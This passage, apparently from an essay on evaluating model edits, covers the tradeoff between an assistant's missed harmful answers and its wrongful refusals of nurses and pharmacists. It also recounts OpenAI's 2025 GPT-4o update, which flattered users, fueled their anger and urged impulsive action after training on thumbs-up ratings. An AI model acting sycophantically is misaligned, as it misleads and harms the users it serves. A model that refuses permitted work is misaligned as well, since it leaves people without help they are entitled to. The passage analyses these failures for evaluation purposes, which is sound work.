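Sampling error could also reverse the choice, but probably doesn't here. If the engineer tested each edit on 100 questions inside the scope, the exact ranges for underreach are 1.1% to 9.9% for edit A and 8.6% to 23.5% for edit B. Even if the true underreach rates were the values in those ranges that most favor A, and the overreach rates had no sampling error, w would have to be at least about 14 for A to be better. If the company's w were 25, the engineer should run more tests before anyone decided.

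Summary scores build in a value of w without stating it. Chen and colleagues use the harmonic mean of edit success and behavior preservation, which is 0.71 for edit A and 0.87 for edit B. B scores higher even for a company that thinks a miss is a hundred times as bad as a wrong refusal.

The formula for harm adds all groups together, so it can hide harm that falls on only one of them. Edit B's 10% could mean that it refuses 10% of each group, or that it refuses 40% of nurses and nobody else. The company can guard against this by setting a limit for each group, such as refusing no more than 15% of nurses, and rejecting any edit that exceeds it. It should write down the limits and w before it sees the results, for the same reason that it recorded its decisions about scope.

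### Good scores and uneasy testers

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company decided whether to release an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company's standard evaluations generally looked good, and users seemed to like the update in a small A/B test, which gives some users the new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. But some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off.

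OpenAI released the update, which flattered users and also validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later.

None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time and its published rules discouraged the behavior. The A/B test was poorly suited to finding it, because people often like being agreed with. The thumbs-up reward had the same flaw, so the test partly repeated the mistake that had caused the problem. OpenAI didn't specify its update with a few examples, whereas the company did so with its transcripts. But the company could make the same mistake by asking its legal team how they like the edited assistant, since they'll probably approve of one that refuses everything.

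In OpenAI's defense, testers have vague doubts about many releases, and people mostly remember the doubts that turned out to be right. A developer that held back every model someone found slightly off might never release anything. OpenAI still decided that behavior problems should be able to block a release, even if the evidence comes from testers' impressions and the A/B results look good.

An easier option is to test the doubt. If a pharmacist says the edited assistant seems cagey, the engineer can ask which replies gave that impression, write fifty similar questions, and compare the original and edited assistants' answers. If the pharmacist is right, the test set gains a group of near cases that nobody had thought of, and if not, the test has delayed the release by a day. The engineer should run these tests on the version the company will release, since changes that look fine separately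 can cause trouble together.

OpenAI limited the damage by giving the model new instructions late on a Sunday, then took about 24 hours to restore the previous version. The company should also be able to switch back quickly, but reversing a dosing edit does harm too, because the original assistant gives doses to anyone who asks. With a w of 9, even edit A does less than half as much harm as no edit. If the company released edit A and nurses complained angrily, it would do better to keep the edit on the public website and turn it off on the hospital's wards while the engineer fixed it.
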